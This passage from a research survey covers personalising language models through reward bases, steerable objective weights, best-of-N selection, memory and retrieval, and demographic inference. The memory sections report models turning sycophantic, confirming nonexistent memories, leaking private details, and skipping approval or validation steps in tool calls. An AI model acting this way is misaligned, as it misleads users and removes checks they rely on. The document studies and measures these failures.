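Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the basis rewards have a clear meaning, so a user's weights may be hard to interpret. In the two-person example, we could replace the basis rewards with the two people's own rewards, (1.6, 0.4) for A and (0.6, 2.4) for B. With weights of (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, the predictions for both people would be the same as before.

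Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, using reward models built like MiCRo. They call the shared rewards experts and the network that weights them the router. With ordinary training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight on every prompt. They added three penalties to the loss. Two push the router to use few experts for each prompt and to use all the experts equally often across prompts, and the third pushes the experts' judgments to be uncorrelated.

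They tested the model on Reddit posts about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without giving it the topic labels. For each expert, they took the 50 posts for which the router gave it the most weight. With the penalties, 85% of these posts belonged to the expert's main topic, compared with 61% without them. The penalties also lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

Distinct experts were also easier to recombine. Wang and colleagues trained a larger model on general preference data, froze its experts and refitted the router to unfamiliar criteria, such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples of each. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while experts trained without the penalties gained 9.6 points to reach 53.5%. The gain was only 2.5 points for simulated users from PersonalLLM, though experts trained without the penalties lost accuracy there.

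The experts are described by the kind of request they handle, such as competition mathematics, summaries of supplied text, or requests for advice. This makes the descriptions easy to understand, but they don't show what a person values in an answer, which suggests some caution.

### Is taste a fixed mix?

LoRe gives each person a single set of weights that applies to every prompt. The preferences it represents can still vary by topic, because the basis rewards depend on the prompt. For example, one basis reward could favour short recipes and long explanations of tax forms, which would suit everyone who shares both preferences. But if people's preferences about recipe length don't predict their preferences about the length of tax advice, each topic needs its own basis rewards. Ten unrelated topics would need at least ten basis rewards, and a new user would have to supply choices on every topic.

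Sui and colleagues found signs that one person's needs vary between requests. They measured how much each shared direction in the adapters helped with each request. Differences between requests from the same person accounted for 83% of the variation in film tagging and 61% in news categorisation. When LINEUP chose its shared adapters from the person's history alone, ignoring the current request, its accuracy on film tagging fell from 63.4% to 58.5%. However, these tasks involve predicting a person's labels, and choices between chatbot answers may vary less between requests.

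Adding up weighted scores also lets any quality compensate for any other. Suppose a person gives correctness and humour a weight of one half each. A correct but dry answer that scores 8 and 0 gets a reward of 4, while a wrong but funny one that scores 0 and 10 gets 5. A weighted sum can't represent someone who enjoys jokes only when the facts are right, unless one of the basis rewards already scores the combination. A basis reward computed by a neural network could do that, but LoRe's experiments used weighted sums of frozen features, which can capture the combination only if the features already do.

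Shared parts work least well for a new user whose preferences are unlike anyone's in the training data. LoRe can adjust only the weights on its existing basis rewards, so after a certain point more choices from that user don't help. Liu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for shared adapters is similarly limited by an error term that depends on how diverse users' preferences are. A private adapter could learn unusual preferences, but only from someone who supplies far more choices than most people do.

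## Steering one model between objectives at the time of answering

The shared rewards that LoRe learns have no names, so nobody could sensibly set their weights by hand. A developer can instead choose the objectives in advance, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and train a reward model for each. A steerable policy then lets someone change the balance between these objectives when it answers, without retraining.

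### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The usual way to combine $N$ objectives is a weighted sum:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Training a policy on $r_w$ with the usual KL penalty gives one compromise between the objectives, and different weights give different compromises. The best compromises make up the Pareto front. A model is on the front if any model that beats it on one reward does worse on another.

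A weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose a question has three possible answers. Answer A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. All three are on the front, since none beats another on both counts. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1-w$, A gets $10w$, B gets $10(1-w)$ and C always gets 4. The larger of the first two is never below 5, so no choice of weights selects C. C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the front is not convex there. Yet a reader who has no use for an answer that scores 0 on either count would pick C, and so would a rule that maximises the lower score.

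A policy that gives A half the time and B the other half averages 5 on both objectives, which looks better than C. Fronts in research papers plot averages over many prompts, so they can't show whether each answer is balanced or the policy alternates between extremes.

The direct way to offer many compromises is to train a separate policy for each set of weights. The alternatives need fewer policies, though some do more work for each answer:

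| Method | Policies trained | Models run to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each set of weights | One per set | One |
| Averaging parameters | One per objective | One |
| Weights or scores in the prompt | One | One |
| Combining models token by token | One per objective | One per objective |
| Reward-guided decoding | None | An existing policy and one or more reward models |
| Best-of-N selection | None | An existing policy, N times, and a reward model |

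### Averaging the parameters of separate models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one model and train a copy of it on each reward. To serve a user with weights $w$, they average the copies' parameters $\theta_i$:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \theta_i$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the brief one, averaging them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.3. A neural network isn't a linear function of its parameters, so we have no general reason to expect the averaged model to behave like a compromise. Averaging tends to work when all the copies come from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. In two summarization tests, averaging two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model produced nearly the same trade-off front as training on many different weighted sums of the objectives.

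In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to six preferences in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one model for each preference, then averaged the three models that matched a simulated user's choices. Six models thus covered eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024.

One baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in its prompt. The averaged models won 53% of the decided comparisons against it when GPT-4 judged the answers, but only 44% when crowdworkers did. Against a model with the same preferences in its prompt but without this training, the averaged models won 55% according to GPT-4 and 62.5% according to the crowdworkers.

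### Putting the weights or scores in the prompt

A developer can also train one policy to respond to numbers in its input. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, do this with ordinary supervised training:

1. Reward models score every answer in a dataset.
2. The developer writes these scores into the prompt and trains the policy to reproduce the answer, with the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_N)$. The policy thereby learns what answers with given scores look like.
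3. The policy writes new answers to prompts that request high scores, and the developer trains it further on the best of them.
4. When a user supplies weights, a formula converts them into target scores for the prompt.

In the simplest version of the formula, any objective with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the highest score in the data as its target. An objective with a smaller weight gets

$$r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})$$

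With two objectives scored from −2 to 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give targets of 2 and −0.4. Equal weights give a target of 2 for both, even if no answer to the prompt could score 2 on both.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, object to target scores because a policy given an impossible target may behave unpredictably. For example, it may be impossible to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* both very helpfully and in very few words. Their method, directional preference alignment, replaces the target scores in the prompt with a direction, which is a list of numbers $v$ whose squares add up to one. The reward is $\sum_i v_i r_i(x,y)$, where $r_i$ is the score for quality $i$, so a negative $v_i$ means the policy is rewarded for showing less of that quality.

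For example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity. An answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets a reward of 20, while one that scores 60 and 30 gets 30. In training, the policy writes several answers for a random prompt and direction, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the answer with the highest reward. The policy thus learns to give the best available answer for a given direction, and such an answer always exists.

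Results also depend on which weights are used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares three fixed ways of drawing them. Drawing mostly even weights worked best when balancing harmlessness with helpfulness, but worst when balancing humour with helpfulness. The paper's method, MAESTRO, continually shifts training towards the weights on which the current policy performs worst. It adds a plain instruction to the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the policy by reinforcement learning on the matching weighted sum of rewards.

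With Llama 2 7B, MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 19 for Rewarded Soups, 20 for Rewards-in-Context and 102 for eleven separate policies. When Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context's scores collapsed, apparently because it had overfitted to the reward models used in its training.

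### Combining models token by token

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that averaging the parameters of single-objective models cannot always produce the best policy for a weighted sum of the objectives. Their alternative, multi-objective decoding (MOD), combines the models' predictions.

It follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The best policy for objective $i$ alone is $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

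$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

because the weights add up to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum, so in theory the single-objective models already contain it. Nobody can compute the product for every possible answer, so MOD applies it to one token at a time. At each step it picks the token $t$ with the highest value of $\prod_i \pi_i(t \mid x, s)^{w_i}$, where $s$ is the text so far. This is an approximation, since the best next token may not lead to the best complete answer.

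Suppose a helpful model gives three next tokens probabilities of 70%, 1% and 29%, and a harmless model gives them 1%, 70% and 29%. With equal weights, MOD scores the first two tokens at √(0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08 each and the third at 0.29. It therefore picks the third token, which has a fair probability under both models, whereas averaging the probabilities would rank that token last.

With equal weights on three objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. MOD did worse than separately trained policies at balancing harmlessness and humour. The models it combines can differ in size but must share a tokenizer, and all of them have to run for every token.

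Reward-guided decoding needs only one policy, whose parameters stay fixed. Reward models adjust its choice of each token:

$$\pi(t \mid x, s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x, s)\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,\, s + t)/\beta}$$

Here the reward models have to score unfinished text, which ordinary reward models don't learn to do. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) describes two such systems. GenARM uses a separate reward model for each objective, while PARM uses a single reward model that takes the objectives' weights as an input.

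*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that chooses the weights instead of the user. For each block of text, it calculates the weights under which the result would score worst, then selects text that scores well even under those weights. In a test with up to ten values as objectives, the method always beat equal weights, but the score for the worst-served value fell as the number of objectives grew.

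### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest way to use a personal reward model is best-of-N selection: the policy writes $N$ answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, worked out when a larger $N$ helps. The expected quality of the chosen answer is approximately

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\,\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality of the candidates, $\sigma$ is how much their quality varies, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. The square root grows slowly, from 1.27 with five candidates to 1.84 with thirty, so six times as many candidates give only 45% more gain. If $\rho$ is zero, extra candidates are wasted, and if it is negative, they make the chosen answer worse.

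An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. For some users, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything. For some prompts, it ranks the candidates backwards. Zhang and He therefore replace $\rho$ with

$$(1-a)\big[(1-b)\,\rho_{+} - b\,|\rho_{-}|\big]$$

where $a$ is the share of users with a correlation below 0.1, $b$ is the share of prompts with a negative correlation, and $\rho_{+}$ and $\rho_{-}$ are the average correlations on the other prompts and on the backwards ones. They measured these quantities on LaMP-4, a benchmark in which a model writes news headlines in the style of a particular author:

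| Reward model | Users with almost no correlation | Prompts ranked backwards | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 33% | 45% | 0.02 |
| One per user, single score | 20% | 33% | 0.09 |
| One per user, mean and variance | 0% | 8% | 0.47 |

The last of these is a kind of distributional reward model. If an answer's measured quality is $q$, its main loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma_q^2 + \frac{(q-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_q^2}$$

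where $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q^2$ are the predicted mean and variance. When the model can't predict an example well, training raises the variance, which reduces that example's influence on the mean. An extra term separates the scores of the best candidates. The variance matters only during training. Penalising uncertain candidates at the time of selection gave no improvement, and a strong penalty made the results worse.

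With 30 candidates, this model's choices scored 0.179 for word overlap with the headline the author had written, 15.5% more than the 0.155 for random choice. Zhang and He also tested a general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, as a judge. They gave it a description of each user and ran a knockout tournament between the candidates. It picked the better of two headlines 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and its winners scored 0.157. A larger judge might do better, though a stronger general model's 1-to-10 ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the overlap scores.

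The size of the gain is uncertain. In other comparisons in the study, random choice scored about 0.129, which makes the same 0.179 a gain of 39.3%. Word overlap is also a crude proxy for an author's opinion, and the test used the 30 users with the longest histories. When the reward models learned from only a tenth of each history, the score fell from 0.134 with five candidates to 0.130 with thirty. Writing the candidates takes most of the time, at about 1.5 seconds each, compared with 2.3 milliseconds to score one.

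### How closely models follow the weights

A policy can give good answers at every setting and still barely respond to the weights. *One Model for All* (2026) uses the term "controllability" for the response to a user's stated preferences, and distinguishes it from alignment with one fixed preference. Karouzos and Aletras measured controllability by span, the difference between the highest and lowest average score on an objective across settings, and by reversals, which occur when raising an objective's weight lowers its average score.

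LambdaMix trains a low-rank adapter for each objective and mixes the adapters according to the objectives' weights. It resembles Rewarded Soups, but trains the adapters together. At each training step, one set of weights determines both the mixture that writes the answers and the importance of each reward. Across eleven settings on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had spans of 1.93 for helpfulness and 1.98 for harmlessness, with one reversal in total. A policy trained with the weights in its prompt had spans of 0.30 and 0.38, with five reversals. When LambdaMix's training varied only the mixture or only the importance of the rewards, neither span exceeded 0.18.

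On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, the larger Qwen3.6-27B had no reversals. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, accuracy increased from 47% to 95% and compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. But these are averages, and a single answer can change in the wrong direction. When asked about manipulative marketing techniques, the 9-billion-parameter model gave a less harmless answer at equal weights than with all the weight on helpfulness.

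Stating the objectives' weights in the prompt works poorly for a model without special training. Lee and colleagues found that, with the same prompts, their trained policy covered four to five times the range of the original model, even on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. They used a 2023 model, so current ones may respond better to stated percentages. *MATO* (2026) reports that prompting alone gave good answers but an uneven front, while Rewards-in-Context and MOD gave smooth fronts but lower scores overall.

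Averaging parameters also only approximates the requested compromise. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models at six weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and tried to reach five weights in between. They compared each attempt with a model trained at the target weight. Averaging the two neighbouring models came closer overall than using the nearest one, but the averaged model's scores still differed detectably from the target's in half of the ten comparisons. The largest gap in helpfulness was at a weight of 0.9. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

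### Who sets the weights

A developer has to decide which objectives to offer before anyone can set their weights. Tsoi and Dönmez argue that some pairs of objectives don't need an adjustable weight. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 3% of answer pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and concision disagreed in 77% of answer pairs, and changing the weights traded one off against the other. The disagreement rate didn't predict the training result on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Helpfulness disagreed with each of three other objectives in only 16% to 19% of answer pairs, yet training lowered the score on the other objective at every weight. The trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, and scores on both objectives rose when Tsoi and Dönmez limited the repetition. The apparent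 conflict may therefore come partly from how the models generated text, but this test can't settle whether the objectives are compatible.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) defines the task as adapting to weights that the user specifies. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could then turn down the weight on harmlessness, and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. Users would then choose within the developer's limits. Tsoi and Dönmez would let the people affected choose which trade-offs to offer.

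Whether people can state their weights seems to be largely untested, and there is good reason to doubt it, because a weight only has meaning relative to the scale of its reward. Suppose one answer scores a point higher on helpfulness and another scores a point higher on harmlessness, so they tie under equal weights. If the developer multiplies all harmlessness scores by ten, the second answer wins, though neither the answers nor the weights have changed. Putting rewards on a common scale helps, but there are several ways to do it. The one Karouzos and Aletras chose improved the range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four of their models, but worsened the range for both models tested on a rewriting task.

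People may find it easier to recognise a balance they like than to express it in numbers. Rame and colleagues suggest trying many mixtures on sample prompts and keeping the one that best satisfies the user. A developer could also fit the weights to a person's choices, as LoRe does, with the advantage that each weight would refer to a named objective.

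## Personalizing through profiles, memory and retrieval

The most widely used assistants rely on in-context personalization, which adds text about the user to the model's input along with the request and keeps the model's parameters the same for everyone. This works with information that most people can state about themselves, such as whether they are vegetarian, whereas few could say how much weight they give to brevity. The text can be a profile, past messages or notes from earlier conversations. Because it is in ordinary language, the user can read and correct it.

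### From a passing remark to an answer

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant, "What should I cook for six people on Saturday?" She doesn't mention that she is vegetarian, but the assistant could still take it into account, in five steps:

1. Capture: weeks earlier, she asked for help with an email to a caterer, which mentioned that she doesn't eat meat. The system picks this out as a lasting fact about her.
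2. Storage: the system saves a short note, "The user is vegetarian", or adds the fact to a running summary. Other notes record that her brother is allergic to nuts and that she finds confirmation messages annoying.
3. Retrieval: when she asks about Saturday, the system searches its notes for those closest in meaning to her question.
4. Insertion: it puts the best matches into the model's input, next to the question.
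5. Use: the model writes an answer based on all of this text, and ideally suggests a vegetarian menu.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the usual way to do the third step. An embedding model turns the question and each note into lists of numbers, $q$ and $v$, and the system ranks the notes by cosine similarity:

$$S(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

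If the question is (0.6, 0.8), the note about being vegetarian is (0.8, 0.6) and the note about her brother is (1, 0), the notes' similarities to the question are 0.96 and 0.60, respectively. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. The system then inserts the $k$ notes with the highest similarity. Since $k$ is usually fixed, it inserts that many even when none is relevant. A system that keeps only a short profile can skip the search and insert the whole profile every time.

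### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

Help pages such as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's guide to personalization in Gemini describe how these features work in practice. Some features depend on the user's plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it can use | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | Notes on separate topics, and past chats on paid plans | Past chats, the user's instructions and connected Google apps |
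| What users can see | A summary, saved memories and some of the sources for an answer | Every topic in memory, and links to the past chats it cites | Their instructions, past chats and some of the sources for an answer |
| What users can change | Correct the summary; edit or delete saved memories | Edit or delete any topic | Edit or delete instructions; delete chats |
| What users can switch off | All memory, or only the use of past chats | Memory, or the search of past chats | The use of past chats, each connected app, or all personalization in one chat |

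Users write custom instructions themselves, whereas memory builds up from their conversations. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example instruction. Users can get a similar effect in Claude by asking it to remember a preference or by editing a topic.

ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that the system still uses, and OpenAI warns that the sources below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Claude saves topics while the user chats, and its settings page lists them all. By default, it doesn't save anything about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* mentions a gluten allergy as something Claude will remember if the user changes this setting. If the nurse had an allergy and didn't change the setting,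 she might have to mention it each time she asked for a recipe. Claude never saves some information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

Deleting a fact about the user often takes more than one step, because it can be stored in several places. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation can leave behind a memory that came from it. To remove a fact that Gemini found in a connected app, the user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. ChatGPT doesn't save new memories from temporary chats, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats can still use existing memories unless the user turns personalization off before the first message.

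### Written profiles and past choices

A system can give the model a description of the user, examples of what the user said or chose, or both. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared these options. SynthesizeMe turns a person's past choices into a prompt for a judge model, which is a language model that predicts which of two answers the person would prefer:

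1. A language model guesses which answer the person chose in each past comparison and explains its guess. SynthesizeMe throws away the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It tries this on ten random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict the person's other choices.
2. The language model uses these explanations and choices to write a persona, a short description of the person's tastes.
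3. With the persona in its input, the model goes through the comparisons again, and SynthesizeMe keeps the set of examples that gives the best predictions.

The final prompt contains the persona and the examples. Ryan and colleagues tested it on people from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, using only comparisons on which other judge models disagreed, so the choices were hard to predict. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the accuracies were:

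| What the judge received about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| A list of facts from past chats, imitating ChatGPT's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM, so only the gains from past choices on PRISM are clear. Adding the persona to the examples did not help this model. A persona alone did seem to help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on Chatbot Arena, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%. A pooled reward model fine-tuned on data from the same sources did better than all of these prompts.

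Ryan and colleagues suggest that examples preserve nuances that a persona leaves out, and their check of the personas is consistent with this. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an assistant, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched a participant's statement. It found a match 56% of the time when the statement came from the right person, and 46% to 47% of the time when it came from a random person. Many of the personas must have been general enough to fit almost anyone.

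The advantage of examples may not last as a person's history grows, because inserting everything becomes expensive. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, trained a small model to write a better profile instead. It works through a history of 32,000 tokens in eight chunks. After each chunk $C_i$, it rewrites its memory:

$$M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1})$$

Each version of the memory $M_i$ can be at most 2,048 tokens long. The model must decide what to keep before it receives the user's question, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the final memory leads to a good answer. With this memory, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 55.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a similar model trained to use the full history. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% with the full history. The small models had trained on 18,000 questions of the same kind, which probably explains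 much of their lead over GPT-5-Chat. The comparison between the two small models is more informative and suggests that a good profile can replace a history 16 times as long.

### Learning what to search for

Retrieval keeps the original text and inserts only a small part of it. A plain search uses the user's question as the query, which can miss what matters most. Searching for "What should I cook for six people on Saturday?" might bring up notes about earlier dinner parties but not the note that the user is vegetarian. A better query would be "dietary restrictions", but the system has to work out what a good answer depends on before it can write that query.

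Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, trained models to reason about what they need to know about a user and search for it. In one example, a user asks how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish. The model reasons that the answer depends on the field and the institution, and searches the user's past questions for both. It finds a question about jobs for people with mathematics doctorates, concludes that the field is mathematics, and answers on that basis. The model can search several times before answering, or answer without searching.

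In training, the model writes five answers to each question, and a judge model scores how well each one covers what the user wanted to know. The training signal also subtracts the score of an answer written without any personal information, to discourage searches that don't help. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.378 |
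| Plain retrieval, with the question as the query | 0.393 |
| Search-R1, an earlier method for training models to search | 0.467 |
| The new method, without the comparison to an unpersonalized answer | 0.474 |
| The new method | 0.526 |

Plain retrieval barely helped, and with another model, Gemma3-4B, it did slightly worse than using no personal information. Much of the improvement came from training the model to search at all, since Search-R1 already achieved most of it. Retrieving more text wasn't always better, as the new method scored 0.526 with three documents per search but 0.467 with five. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the trained models may have learned partly to write answers that this judge scores highly.

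### Getting the user wrong

A model can find the right text and still misinterpret it. PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, uses 1,000 simulated users who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, as the nurse did in her email to the caterer. The researchers tested OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-5. Removing unrelated conversations, which cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, did not significantly change the models' accuracy. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble working out what the remarks implied about the user than finding them.

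Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. The models seem to have filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions based on the user's background. This is a serious weakness in a personalization method, because people whose tastes are unusual for their group have the most to gain from personalization.

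The models also often mistook other people's preferences for the user's own. On four-option questions that required telling the two apart, their accuracy was only 17.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. An assistant might conclude that the nurse is allergic to nuts, for example, because she once asked for a snack that was safe for her brother. GPT-5 wrote the conversations and the questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to real users, and newer models may do better. But the same ambiguity arises in real conversations, since people often ask assistants for help on behalf of a child, a client or a friend.

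### Using memories where they don't belong

An accurate memory can still make an answer worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization and divides it into three types. Irrelevance means bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them, such as mentioning the nurse's diet when she asks what Roman soldiers ate. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy, or confirming a memory that doesn't exist. Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions, such as recommending lentils every time she asks about food.

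Their benchmark has 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. Across the models and memory systems they tested, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring up personal details it never received. The differences between memory systems are more informative. With GPT-4o-mini, plain retrieval scored 56.0 out of 100, while MemOS, a more elaborate system, scored 41.9. On LoCoMo, which tests whether a system can recall facts from long conversations, plain retrieval scored 48.7 and MemOS scored 77.9. A developer who tests only recall would therefore choose MemOS, even though it overuses memory more.

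Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, such as when a user who mostly discussed cooking asked about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. The models then gave the retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

In their study of memory search, Zhang and colleagues measured similar failures in six models with four memory systems, including OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can also carry out tasks with other software. They counted a leak when a memory from one part of the user's life affected an unrelated task, such as a medical detail influencing a work email. The leakage rate depended much more on the model than on the memory system. Across the four systems, GPT-5.1 leaked in at most 2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% to 26%, and the small Qwen-3-8B in 71% to 81%.

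Averaged over the models, the rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to roughly 37.5–44.9% with it. GPT-5.1 again did best, but its rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%.

Memory also changed tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. A note that a user is impatient could lead the model to skip a validation step or an approval in an unrelated work task. If the nurse's assistant could order groceries, her dislike of confirmation messages might lead it to place a large order without checking with her. Models chose unsafe or unsuitable settings in 22.9% to 54.3% of these tests without memory, and in 37.1% to 97.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate without memory, at 22.9%, but its rate rose to between 77.1% and 91.4% with memory, so a model that is careful by default can still give too much weight to a note about personality.

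### Filtering memories before the model uses them

The simplest remedy is to ask a model to check whether the retrieved notes are relevant before it answers. Another is to compress the notes, focusing on the question. Hu and colleagues tried five methods of these two kinds. With GPT-4o-mini, the strongest raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered LoCoMo scores by up to 8.5%, because they sometimes removed notes that the model needed. The methods that left recall intact improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

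Zhang and colleagues instead changed the search itself. Their filter, MemGate, is a small network with about 9 million parameters that compares the request with each candidate note. For every number in the note's embedding, it outputs a value between 0 and 1, and together these values form the gate $g$. The system multiplies the embedding by the gate and then ranks the notes by the new similarity:

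$$S_{\text{gated}}(q, v) = S(q,\; v \odot g)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. Suppose a request is (0.6, 0.8) and an unsuitable note is (0.8, 0.6), so that their similarity is 0.96. A gate of (1, 0.1) turns the note into (0.8, 0.06) and lowers the similarity to 0.66. The network learned its gates from 1,640 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, each with a request, a suitable note and an unsuitable one. The loss was a version of DPO, with an extra penalty for weakening the suitable notes.

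The failure rates for OpenClaw running on GPT-4o-mini were:

| Failure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage between topics | – | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Sycophancy | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Altered tool calls | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |

The filter increased the median search time only slightly, from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds, and the LoCoMo score rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training examples and judged the failures, so the filter may partly reflect that model's criteria for which memories are suitable.

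MemGate nearly eliminated leakage but did little about sycophancy. A note about the user's diet is out of place in a work email, so a filter can learn to rank it lower. But if the nurse believes that a certain diet cures migraines and asks whether it does, a note about her belief is relevant to the question. The model may need the note to understand why she is asking, but it still has to tell her what the evidence supports.

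## When the model guesses who the user is

Memory systems mostly store what users have said about themselves, but a model can also tailor its answers to what it guesses about them. If someone mentions being a nurse and asks which shoes to buy for long shifts, the model might assume that the nurse is a woman and recommend women's shoes. This is implicit personalization, in which a model changes its answers based on what it infers about the user from indirect cues. *IP-Dialog* (2025) credits the concept to a 2024 paper by Zhijing Jin and colleagues.

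The text contains a cue (the job), and the model infers an attribute from it (woman) and changes its answer (women's shoes). Researchers can see the cue and the answer, but they can't directly see the inference, which happens inside the model. They need separate evidence for it, because a cue can also change an answer without any inference about the user.

### Changing only the cue

In a matched-pair test, a researcher gives the model the same request twice, changing only the cue about the user, and compares the answers. Social scientists use the same design to detect discrimination, for example by sending employers similar applications under different names.

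Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran this test with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. To signal that a user was Black, they stated it, gave the user a name such as Tyrone, rewrote the question in African American English ("I done had unexplained weight loss"), or put a Black user's real chatbot conversation before it. They also asked each model to infer the user's race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black":

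| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Name (three lists of names) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Different cues also led to contradictory conclusions about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with at least one cue and less favourable answers with another. A researcher who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported about a third of the time.

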